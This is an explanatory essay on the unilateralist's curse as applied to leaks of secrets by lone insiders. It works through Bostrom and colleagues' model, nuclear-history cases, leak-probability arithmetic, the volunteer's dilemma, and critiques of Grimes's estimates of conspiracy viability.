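# The unilateralist's curse and leaks by a single dissenting insider

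## What is the unilateralist's curse, and why does it apply to secrets?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take an action too often when any one of several well-meaning members can take it alone, because the decision rests with whoever judges the action most favourably. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces it with a hypothetical example. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also give somebody a devastating biological weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

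Nobody in this story is greedy. The scientist who talks wants what the others want, and may have thought about it harder than they have. The trouble lies in the arrangement: each of them can publish and none of them can stop another, so the majority's opinion has no effect on what happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, one in which each member of a group can take an action whatever the others think. (They count the mirror image too, where a single "spoiler" can block something that needs everyone's agreement.)

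The argument first circulated in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an Oxford working paper. In one of its other opening examples, a player reveals a surprise party to the coach. In another, any of twenty countries could cool the planet with sulphate aerosols, and nineteen decline but one goes ahead. So two of the three examples involve someone letting information out. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists leaks about weapons technologies first among its own examples of the curse.

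### From an initiative to a secret

Bostrom and colleagues write about an "initiative" of any kind. Here, the initiative is the release of a secret. An insider is a person with authorised access who could release the secret, and a leak is an unauthorised release by an insider. N is the number of insiders who could each leak the secret alone. V\*, the true value of release, is how much better or worse the world would be if the secret came out than if it were kept. It is negative when secrecy is right.

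Nobody can observe V\*, the true value of releasing the secret. Each insider has only an estimate, which is V\* plus some error, and releases the secret if that estimate exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version of the model, the threshold is zero, so an insider releases the secret whenever release looks better than silence.

Suppose five insiders guard a secret whose V\* is −1, in whatever units one likes. Their estimates come out at −2.1, −1.6, −1.0, −0.4 and +0.2. The average is −0.98, almost exactly right, and four of the five want silence. The secret gets out anyway, because the fifth estimate is above zero. The insider who puts the highest value on release is also the one who most disapproves of the secrecy, and that person has just decided for all five. With more insiders the top estimate tends to climb, and the chance that somebody wrongly lands above zero rises towards certainty.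 (The exception, which the working paper proves in a note, is a secret so harmful that nobody could ever misjudge it badly enough.)

A harmful leak needs only one insider to make a large enough mistake, whereas a beneficial leak fails to happen only if every insider is too cautious. A large group of potential leakers is therefore bad at protecting information that should stay secret but quite good at exposing information that should be public, and any defence of the lone leaker will rely on that strength.

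### The auction and the jury

Bostrom and colleagues model the unilateralist's curse on the winner's curse, which economists have long studied in auction theory. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are about right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the winner overpays. Winning is therefore evidence that the winner has overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the winner may have paid more than anyone else thought the item was worth.

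An insider who finds that a hundred informed colleagues have all kept quiet has evidence that their own estimate of the leak's value may be too high. Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy, the principle of conformity, under which people in that position should become less willing to act alone.

In the winner's curse, a bidder seeks private gain and bears any loss personally, while in the unilateralist's curse, a leaker is trying to serve the common good and any loss falls on everybody. This probably makes it harder for leakers to learn from their mistakes. A firm that keeps overpaying at auctions sees the losses in its accounts, but most leakers leak only once and never learn the leak's true value, V\*.

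The usual reason for trusting large groups is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror is right more than half the time and jurors make mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the obverse of this result. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, but its highest estimate gets further from it.

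If each person's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average of five estimates has a typical error of about 0.45, and the average of a hundred has a typical error of 0.1. But the highest of five estimates is too high by about 1.2 on average, and the highest of a hundred by about 2.5. A hundred insiders who pooled their views would therefore judge much better than five. If they act separately, the decision depends on the highest estimate, which is usually much further off with a hundred people than with five.

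### Two nuclear cases

Bostrom and colleagues give two historical examples from nuclear physics. Neither is quite like a leak by an insider, but the differences are informative.

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, prepared an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Bostrom and colleagues, only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had chosen not to reveal it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. They accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb, but judged that the benefit of undermining the secrecy outweighed that risk.

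Warren, the federal judge who heard the government's case in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), disagreed and issued a preliminary injunction. He found that the article could help a medium-sized nation move faster towards a weapon, and he saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The editor, Erwin Knoll, had told the court he was "totally convinced" that publication would bring the United States substantial benefit. After reading the experts' sworn statements, Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions". That comes close to describing honest estimates scattered around an unknown V\*. Even Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, told the article's author that bomb designs should stay secret.

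The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no security clearance. *Explosion over data in "The H-Bomb Secret"*, in Time, reported that he had visited federal nuclear facilities with the government's cooperation, and The Christian Science Monitor described him as working from public sources and interviews with unsuspecting scientists. He and his editors were outsiders, so this was not a leak in the sense used here. But the case shows that a technical secret can be released by more people than those on the access list, because anyone able to work it out independently could also release it.

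The end of the case also shows that restraining one publisher does not keep a secret when any other publisher could release it. While the injunction against *The Progressive* held, Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who researched nuclear weapons as a hobby, put his own rougher design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

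The second example is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised early in 1939 that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, so a chain reaction and an enormous explosion might be possible. Bostrom and colleagues write that he vowed to tell no one, correctly assuming that other scientists could release the same information. When war broke out, he changed his mind, confided in colleagues, and so "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project.

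Rotblat's own recollections confirm that he changed his mind. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he described pushing the idea away, worrying that German scientists might lack his scruples, and struggling with the question all summer until Germany overran Poland. He told Maurizi, in *Il mio no all'atomica*, that he then went to James Chadwick, the physicist he worked with in Liverpool, and suggested that they begin work on the bomb.

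The rest of the story is a weaker example of a secret getting out, and "unilaterally triggered" overstates what happened. The choice Rotblat described was mainly whether to *work* on a bomb. He also told Maurizi that German publications were already mentioning the possibility of one, and French physicists had raised the prospect of a chain reaction in *Nature* in April 1939. The British government's committee on the bomb grew out of a memorandum that two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in Birmingham in March 1940.

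Rotblat's case does show how an estimate can change. He knew the same physics in September as in February, but the value he put on acting went from negative to positive because the world around him had changed. His estimate changed again at Los Alamos, where he saw how vast an effort the bomb required. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its own project, and he resigned. Resigning ended his work on the bomb, but he could not take back what he had already told people.

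Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either decision was a mistake. Their clear case of harm is Thomas Austin, the grazier who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Their historical examples therefore show that unilateralist situations occur, but provide rather little evidence that releasing secrets in particular has turned out badly.

### What the model assumes

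All the insiders in the model want the common good and differ only in their estimates of it. The model therefore fits leaks made for reasons of conscience, which is what "leak" means from here on unless stated otherwise. It doesn't fit spying, where someone passes a secret to a chosen recipient for money or out of loyalty to another side, or accidents such as leaving a laptop on a train, which involve no judgement about whether to release the secret. An employee who takes a concern to a regulator through a channel the law provides is authorised to do so, so that isn't a leak. Wider access probably brings more spying and accidents too, but only because it creates more opportunities, since neither depends on who has the most favourable estimate of the release's value.

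The model also treats disagreement as error in estimating a single true value, V\*. Knoll and Warren disagreed partly about facts, such as how much the article would help a foreign weapons programme, but they may also have disagreed about how to weigh open debate against the danger of nuclear war. If two insiders weigh such goods differently, neither has made a mistake that averaging would correct, and it is unclear what V\* refers to. Bostrom and colleagues stay neutral on what the common good consists of, so they do not resolve this difficulty.

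The arithmetic assumes that insiders' errors are independent, so that one insider's error gives no information about another's. The working paper acknowledges in a note that real people have overlapping information and are unsure how many others there are. Insiders read the same briefings and came through the same hiring process. When their errors are correlated, the hundredth insider adds little to the spread of opinion, and the curse is weaker than their number suggests. The majority is also less trustworthy, because everyone can be wrong at once.

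The model also assumes that the insiders are equally able to act and that the release has the same value whoever makes it. Real insiders differ in what they can reach, how credible they are and what they stand to lose. The prospect of prison raises the threshold for leaking well above zero for most people. Bostrom and colleagues allow that the curse may be useful where it offsets a bias towards caution, though they suspect such cases are rare. It seems doubtful that they are rare among leaks, since employers and courts punish people far more often for speaking than for keeping quiet.

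Finally, each insider acts on a raw estimate, without adjusting it for being in a unilateralist situation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rightly objects that people discuss the curse as though it affected any group of agents. Agents who know the structure of their situation can correct for it, at least in principle, and the curse applies at full strength only to those who don't.

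### Why secrets are a hard case

The curse is milder when a unilateral action can be undone, though people still waste effort reversing one another's mistakes. Publishing a secret can't be undone, whereas an insider who stays silent today can usually still speak next month. Secrecy therefore lasts only if every insider stays silent for as long as the secret matters, and a single dissenter can end it by acting once.

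Warren based his injunction on a similar asymmetry, which he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court or legislature could repair that, whereas wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to thermonuclear war. His reasoning depends on what the secret is about. If the secret conceals a harm already under way, waiting also does irreversible damage, because later disclosure can't help the people harmed in the meantime.

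Journalists who receive leaks do not reliably act as a check. Bostrom and colleagues observe that news outlets holding sensitive material, such as the documents from Wikileaks and Edward Snowden, are also in a unilateralist situation, since the material gets out if just one outlet decides that the public interest outweighs the risk. If one editor turns an insider away, the insider can try another.

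Secrecy also obstructs the most natural remedy, which is to consult others. An insider may not know who else has access, and so can't tell how many others have looked at the same facts and stayed quiet. Asking people outside the group is worse, because explaining the question may reveal the secret. In the working paper's opening example, the few experts who know how to make HIV spread through the air cannot ask the public whether to release the method, because the public would have to learn the method to judge.

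## How fast does the chance of a leak grow with the number of insiders?

The chance of a leak grows almost in proportion to the number of insiders while it is small, then levels off as it approaches certainty. How fast it grows depends on p, the chance that a given insider leaks over a stated period such as a year. A leak becomes as likely as not with four insiders if p is 16%, and with about five hundred if p is 0.135%.

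Both figures assume that insiders judge independently and that leaking does them no harm. As the number of insiders grows, the chance of a leak rises more slowly if their judgments are correlated, and it can fall if leaking harms the leaker.

### From one insider's error to the group's

An insider leaks when their estimate, V\* plus an error d, comes out above zero. That happens when d is larger than −V\*. If V\* is −1, for instance, the insider has to overrate release by more than 1. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. Then F(−V\*) is the chance that the insider keeps the secret, and the chance of a leak by that insider is

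p = 1 − F(−V\*)

Each insider keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all N of them keep it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance P that at least one of them leaks is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which V\* is −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of such errors fall below +1, so p is about 16%. The chance of a leak is then 29% with two insiders, 50% with four and 82% with ten. Each additional insider adds less than the one before, because a leaker changes the outcome only if everyone else would have kept quiet. The first insider adds 16 percentage points and the tenth adds about 3.

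For a graver secret, with V\* at −3, an insider has to overrate release by three standard deviations to leak it, which happens about 0.135% of the time. The chance of a leak is then 1.3% with ten insiders, 12.6% with a hundred and 74% with a thousand. When p is small, P is roughly N times p as long as that product is well below 1, and P passes one half when N reaches about 0.7 divided by p, which here is 514 people.

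These figures give V\* in standard deviations of the insiders' error, so a secret's safety depends on how harmful release would be relative to how unsure the insiders are about the harm. Suppose the secret is just as dangerous but the insiders are twice as unsure, perhaps because the technology is new. A V\* of −3 then becomes −1.5, and p rises to 6.7%. The chance that at least one of ten insiders leaks the secret rises from about one in 75 to about one in two.

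In a note to the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues multiply V\* by P to get the expected value of leaving the decision to the insiders. With five insiders, the expected loss peaks at 0.58, for a mildly harmful secret with V\* near −1, because so small a group rarely leaks graver secrets. With a thousand insiders, someone is more likely to leak a graver secret by honest mistake, and the expected loss peaks at 2.6, for a secret with V\* of about −2.7.

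Caution among all insiders delays this growth but doesn't stop it. If everyone's errors centre on −1 instead of zero, p for the secret with V\* = −1 falls from 16% to 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred insiders leaks it is still 90%. A higher threshold has the same effect, because an insider who leaks only when release looks better than silence by at least 2 treats a secret with V\* = −1 as an insider with a threshold of zero treats one with V\* = −3. However, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* shows that P need not approach certainty if insiders also consider what the others' silence implies.

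A secret that ought to come out usually does, and this becomes more likely as more insiders know it. If the true value of release, V\*, is +1, the chance that every insider wrongly decides against release is 16% with one insider, 2.5% with two and about 0.01% with five.

### How much depends on the tail

For a grave secret, p is the chance of an unusually large error, so it depends on the far end, or tail, of the error distribution. A bell curve has very thin tails, but there is some reason to think human error has fatter ones. *Not Normal*, a study of published scientific measurements, found that their errors typically follow a Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails. The lower its parameter ν, the fatter the tails, and for most measurements ν was between about 2 and 4. Up to 10% of results disagreed by more than five standard deviations. Even the best scientists,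 working on well-understood quantities with similar methods, seemed unable to do much better than a ν of 10, at which errors beyond five standard deviations are about a thousand times as common as under a bell curve.

Unlike those scientists, insiders have no instruments or established methods for estimating the social effects of a disclosure, so their errors probably have tails at least as fat, though this is an extrapolation.

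The table gives the chance of a leak under a bell curve and under a Student's t distribution with ν = 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so they differ only in shape.

| V\* | Errors | p | P, N = 10 | P, N = 100 | P, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Bell curve | 15.9% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −1 | Fat tails | 9.1% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | Bell curve | 0.135% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 74% |
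| −3 | Fat tails | 0.69% | 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% |
| −6 | Bell curve | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| −6 | Fat tails | 0.095% | 0.95% | 9.1% | 61% |

For the mildest secret, fat tails make a leak less likely. If two distributions have the same standard deviation and one has more huge errors, it must also have more tiny ones, which don't cause leaks. But the fat-tailed p is five times the bell-curve value at −3 and about a million times the bell-curve value at −6.

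If errors follow a bell curve, a truly catastrophic secret is safe from honest misjudgement even among a thousand insiders, because almost nobody could be that wrong. If the errors have fat tails, doubling the harm from −3 to −6 cuts p, the chance that a given insider mistakes the harm for a benefit, only by a factor of seven, and a thousand insiders will more likely than not include someone who makes that mistake. It is hard to tell in advance which curve applies, because an organisation would have to observe thousands of comparable insiders to distinguish a p of 0.1% from one of practically zero, and few secrets that serious have ever had so many insiders.

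Screening might help by cutting off the tail of the error distribution. If an employer could reliably exclude everyone capable of an error larger than 3, no insider would leak a secret with a V\* below −3, however many people knew it. But this is a demanding condition, because screening that misses one in a thousand of these people only thins the tail.

### When insiders err together

Correlated judgements weaken the curse. Suppose a hundred insiders guard a secret, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in an ordinary year. Each year there is also a 5% chance of a scandal, such as the discovery that management lied about a safety test. In a scandal year, each insider's chance of leaking rises to 2%.

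The chance of a leak is 9.5% in an ordinary year and 87% in a scandal year. The average, weighted by how often each kind of year occurs, is 13.4%. An insider's average p across both kinds of year is 0.195%, and a hundred independent insiders with that p would have a 17.7% chance of producing a leak.

The expected number of leakers is the same in both calculations, about 0.2 a year, but the scandal concentrates them in the same year. In a scandal year there is a 60% chance that two or more insiders leak, and a second leak of the same secret adds little to the first. P is a concave function of p, meaning that it rises less steeply as p increases. If the average of p stays the same, variation in p from year to year therefore lowers the average of P.

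In this example, scandals occur in one year in twenty but account for about a third of the years with a leak. Estimating p from quiet years alone gives an annual risk of 9.5%, which is too low. Using the long-run average of p and assuming independence gives 17.7%, which is too high, and misses how sharply the risk rises once a scandal breaks.

Correlation reduces the chance of a leak more in large groups. With ten insiders, the probability of a leak is 1.86% in the scandal version and 1.93% in the independent version. With a thousand, the probabilities are 65% and 86%.

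Shared information has a similar effect on judgements about V\*. Suppose errors again follow a bell curve, but half of their variance comes from something all the insiders share, such as a briefing that overstates or understates the danger. For the secret with V\* = −3, the chance of a leak among a thousand insiders drops from 74% to about 17%, the same as for about 140 fully independent insiders. If everyone makes exactly the same error, P equals p, whatever the value of N. Adding fifty people from another department, with different training and sources, may therefore raise the risk more than adding fifty from the same department.

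### When only the leaker pays

So far the insiders have disagreed about release and risked nothing by leaking. Suppose instead that they all want the secret out, but whoever leaks it will lose their career or go to prison. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses the general form of this situation, a game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits everybody.

Every insider gains a benefit b if the secret comes out, whoever leaks it. Only the leaker suffers a harm c, which is smaller than b, so an insider with no colleagues would leak. An insider with colleagues would rather someone else did it, so the best choice is to leak if nobody else will and otherwise to stay silent.

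The group could solve the problem by agreeing on who should act. Diekmann found that the game has a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely. But insiders who want to leak can hardly discuss it openly. Without an agreement, the natural outcome to examine is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every insider leaks with the same probability and none could do better by changing their own.

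For that to hold, leaking and staying silent must be equally attractive. Leaking yields b − c for certain. Let q be the chance that a given insider stays silent. An insider who stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 of the others stay silent too, so silence is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives

q^(N−1) = c/b

and the chance that all N insiders stay silent is

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

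If the cost is half the benefit, a lone insider is certain to leak. The chance of a leak falls to 75% with two insiders, 58% with five and 54% with ten, and approaches 50% (1 − c/b) as the number grows. Each individual's chance of leaking falls much faster, from 50% with two insiders to 7% with ten and 0.7% with a hundred.

In equilibrium, a hundred potential leakers are less likely to produce a leak than two. Whatever the size of the group, each insider must face the same chance, c/b, that all the others will stay silent, because only then are leaking and waiting equally worthwhile. The chance that the whole group stays silent is c/b multiplied by the insider's own chance of staying silent, q. This product rises with the size of the group because q rises towards 1.

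With five insiders, the two models give nearly identical numbers. In the unilateralist's curse with V\* = −1, each insider leaks with a probability of 15.9% and the group with a probability of 58%. The figures for the volunteer's dilemma with c/b = 0.5 differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Every leak is a mistake in the first model but benefits everyone in the second, so the leak rate among groups of five would not be enough to tell whether leaks were harmful or beneficial. With ten insiders, the chance of a leak would rise to 82% if they were misjudging a harmful leak, but fall to 54% if they were waiting for one another to act.

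### Unequal insiders

The fall from 75% to 54% depends on everyone having the same amount to lose by acting. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) compares that game with one in which a single "strong" member has less to lose than the rest. Paradoxically, the strong member acts least often in the mixed equilibrium. Someone with little to lose will hesitate only if the others are very likely to act, so the others must act more often to keep the strong member undecided. Przepiorka and Diekmann point out that this equilibrium is evolutionarily unstable. In the stable one, the strong member always acts and nobody else does, whatever the size of the group.

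Among insiders, the strong member might be someone about to retire on a secure pension. Colleagues can leave the leak to that person only if they know who it is, which secrecy often prevents. The solution therefore seems more likely to work in a small team than in a large organisation.

Other insiders may think the secret should come out but would never accept retaliation for revealing it. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) adds such people to the game and uses whistleblowing as an example. Some people value the outcome at more than c and the rest value it at less. Everyone knows the share of people in each group, but not which colleagues belong to which. A group of witnesses is more likely than a lone witness to report malpractice when few people would accept retaliation, and less likely when most would.

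Suppose that c is still half of b for insiders willing to bear it, and that 90% of insiders are willing. The chance of a leak is then 90% with one insider, 75% with two and 54% with ten. If only 5% are willing, a willing insider in a small group can't count on there being another, so every willing insider leaks, and the chance of a leak is P = 1 − (1 − p)^N with p at 5%. It rises from 5% with one insider to 40% with ten. It peaks at about 52% with fifteen, because willing insiders then begin to wait for one another, and falls slowly towards 50% in larger groups.

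How much a person would lose by acting can also vary continuously, with each person knowing only their own loss. Battaglini and Palfrey find in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that the chance that somebody acts may then rise over some range of group sizes and fall over another. People in a larger group are more tempted to wait for others to act, but the group is also more likely to include someone who would lose little by acting.

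Leakers might also share the burden of acting. If several people come forward at once, an employer may find it harder to punish them all. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) models a burden on each volunteer that shrinks exponentially with the number of volunteers. Each person is still less willing to act in a larger group, but if the burden is low enough to begin with, the chance that somebody acts can rise with N. The model seems to fit open whistleblowing better than leaking, because people who leak in secret can't see one another doing it, and investigators often catch them one at a time.

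Theory alone doesn't settle whether larger groups expose wrongdoing less often, because the many variants of the model make different predictions. In the laboratory experiment reported in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, contrary to the basic model's prediction.

### Disagreement or fear

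The right model depends on why insiders stay silent. If they think release would do harm, their silence reflects their estimates of V\*, and the leak formula applies, as it does to the scientists with the airborne HIV variant. If they think release would do good but are afraid, or expect someone else to do it, they are in a volunteer's dilemma. A dozen engineers who all know that their company has falsified a test are closer to this second case.

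The difference also affects what a dissenter can learn from colleagues. Their silence suggests that the dissenter has overestimated the value of release only if they keep quiet because they disagree. If they keep quiet out of fear, the dissenter learns something about the penalties but almost nothing about V\*, and the silence alone doesn't show which reason applies.

Many organisations have secrets of both kinds, and often the same people know them. If a company doubles the number of staff with access to its files, a dangerous design in those files becomes more likely to leak, nearly twice as likely if the risk was small. The effect on evidence of wrongdoing depends on how many staff would risk their jobs to expose it. If very few would, doubling the number makes exposure more likely too. But if most would, exposure may become slightly less likely, because each of them has more colleagues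 who might do it instead, and so more reason to wait.

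## Do secrets known to more people really leak more?

Secrets known to more people probably do leak more, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The best-known estimate of p, the chance that one insider leaks in a given year, is based on three scandals and a model that assumes leaks become more likely as more people know the secret. Experiments are more informative, and they show that people in larger groups are often less willing to act, but that larger groups still usually contain someone who does.

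### A leak rate from three scandals

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would need more people than can keep a secret. His model treats the leak formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as a constant yearly rate of exposure, so the chance L that the secret has come out after t years is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

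A constant rate means that a secret forty years old is as likely to come out next year as one that began yesterday.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved the formula for p.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
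| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama without effectively treating them, until its employee Peter Buxtun went to the press in 1972. In the FBI case, Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist in the bureau's laboratory, spent years reporting that many of its forensic tests were unsound.

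Grimes deliberately used head counts that are too large, because a larger N makes each person look more discreet and so gives a p that favours the conspirators. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and the 6,700 is the modern officer corps of the whole Public Health Service. He then asked how many people could share a secret for a given period while keeping the risk of exposure under 5%. The middle column below gives his answers, and the right-hand column applies the same formula to the FBI rate, which he set aside.

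| Period | Largest group at 4.09 in a million | Largest group at 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2,521 | 42 |
| 10 years | 1,257 | 20 |
| 20 years | 628 | 10 |
| 50 years | 251 | 4 |
| 100 years | 125 | 2 |

At the lower rate, a Moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years.

The two columns differ by a factor of about sixty, and nothing in the model explains which of them a new secret belongs in.

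### Mistakes in the formula

Three days after the article appeared, a reader using the name nmrqip (2016) posted a comment on the journal's site, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that pointed out an error. Grimes had also modelled one-off events whose participants gradually die, and had put a shrinking N into an equation that holds only when N is constant. In one of his examples, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again.

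Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing leak rate over time instead of using only its final value. The results for groups of constant size don't change. For a one-off event whose participants are 40 years old on average, the largest group that keeps the chance of a leak within ten years to 5% becomes about 1,328 people. That is slightly more than the 1,257 for a group of constant size, because few people die in their forties.

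Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the article, replied to the critics that the error had understated the risk of exposure and so did not undermine the conclusions. He also argued that three estimates of p were better than none, though other commenters thought three were too few to support anything. According to a critique in the magazine Little Atoms, even a corrected version would be a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions plugged in.

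Even with the correction, the model has another problem, because its results depend on the unit of time. Grimes's earlier article counts in years, while *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses practically the same p but counts in weeks. In the earlier article, 714,000 drug company employees hiding a cancer cure reach a 95% chance of exposure after 3.17 years. In the later one, about 887,000 reach it after 45 weeks. The extra employees explain very little of that difference. Because 1 − (1 − p)^N can't exceed 1, counting in years allows at most one exposure a year on average, however many people know, while counting in weeks allows up to fifty-two.

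Treating each person's year as a separate chance to leak removes the problem:

L(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

This is the ordinary leak formula with N × t in place of N. For groups of a few thousand at the lower rate, the two versions give almost the same results, so the limits in the table still hold. The choice of unit matters only for the enormous conspiracies that the article was written to rule out.

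### What the three cases leave open

A formula that assumes exposure becomes more likely as more people know a secret isn't evidence that it does. The three cases show no such pattern. The secrets known to 500 and 30,000 people each lasted six years, and the one known to 6,700 lasted twenty-five. But three cases are too few to be evidence against the relationship.

All three of these secrets came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many others stayed hidden. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging toupees by the ones you notice, which are bound to be the bad ones.

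This bias can be very large. Suppose a hundred organisations each have a secret known to 1,000 people, and the true p is one in a million. Over ten years, about one of the secrets will leak. If it leaks after five years, the method used for PRISM and Tuskegee gives a p of about 149 in a million from that case alone, roughly 150 times too high. A sound estimate would divide the single leak by the million person-years that all hundred organisations accumulated, including the ninety-nine that kept their secrets.

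Grimes concedes that using exposed cases might inflate p, but thinks his generous head counts more than make up for it. He adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly, but Watergate is also an exposed case, so it has the same selection problem. The generous head counts do lower p, possibly by as much as the exposed cases raise it. If only 300 people at the NSA understood what PRISM was, p becomes 409 in a million, and the largest group that could keep such a secret for five years at a 5% risk of exposure falls from 2,521 to 25. But the sizes of both errors are unknown, and there's no particular reason for them to cancel.

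The lower rate is per employee on the payroll. An organisation that multiplies it by only the number of staff who know a secret will probably greatly underestimate the risk.

The same difficulty arises with the supposed Moon landing hoax. Hagen suggests that a hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. At the lower rate, a hoax known to 300 people would have a 6% chance of exposure in fifty years. Grimes answers that a scientific fraud can't be confined to such a small group, because other scientists test the claim and would have to join the cover-up. That reply is reasonable for a false claim that outsiders can check, but it doesn't apply to a true secret such as a weapon design, which outsiders may never be able to examine.

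Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee case. Grimes counts from 1947, on the grounds that the study became unethical once penicillin was available, but doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting forty years instead of twenty-five lowers p to about 2.6 in a million. Hagen treats those forty years as a simple proof that the whole analysis is invalid, which seems too strong, because even at 4.09 in a million, 6,700 people have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for forty years. The case does undermine the claim that conspiracies of a thousand or more "quickly become untenable". Hagen accepts that a larger conspiracy is more prone to exposure if everything else is equal.

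Another objection is that leaks often fail to expose anything. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed parts of the surveillance. According to Hagen, little came of this until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Another group, which included an employee of the Public Health Service, sent an editorial about the study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and nothing happened. People were therefore leaking more often than the dates of exposure suggest.

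How much this matters depends on the secret. Evidence of wrongdoing usually has no effect until the public believes it. A method for making a weapon can do harm once a single capable recipient believes it, and that recipient can test it, so the rate of successful exposures understates the danger of leaks of this kind.

Finally, Grimes defines p to include accidents as well as whistleblowing, but all three exposures were deliberate, so we can't learn anything about accidents from them. Whitehurst's case is also doubtful as a leak in the sense used here, because he complained to his superiors and then to the Department of Justice. The other two leakers believed they were exposing serious wrongs. Their cases may help us estimate how often insiders reveal an abuse, but they are almost no help in estimating how often insiders release a secret with a negative V\*, which is the case the unilateralist's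 curse is about.

A rate from 1972 also may not apply today. Schneier (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, quotes the law professor Peter Swire, who argues that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years are now more prone to leak. Under the constant-rate model, by contrast, a secret shared by 10,000 people has a half-life of about 17 years in any decade.

### Bletchley Park and the Manhattan Project

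Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War, had a staff of about 9,000 at its peak in early 1945. The British public learned what they had done only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. (A French intelligence officer had told part of the story the year before.)

At a leak rate of 4.09 in a million, 9,000 people would have had a 35% chance of keeping a secret for those 29 years. At the FBI rate, they would have had practically no chance. The number who knew the essential fact, that Britain was reading Germany's Enigma cipher, is much less certain, because many staff saw only their own step in the work. Even if only 1,000 knew, their chance of keeping the secret at the FBI rate would have been about one in 500. So Bletchley is decent evidence that the FBI rate doesn't apply to every secret.

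The Bletchley Park case suggests that a large group can keep a secret for a long time if hardly anyone in it doubts that the secret is worth keeping. During the war, almost everyone there must have thought that release would be disastrous, and the law threatened anyone who talked afterwards. In the model's terms, the true value of release (V\*) was far below zero and the threshold for acting was high.

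But Bletchley did leak. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to Soviet intelligence. The Soviets knew during the war that Britain was reading German messages, the British public learned only three decades later, and Germany never found out. Whether such a secret counts as kept depends on whom it was meant to be kept from.

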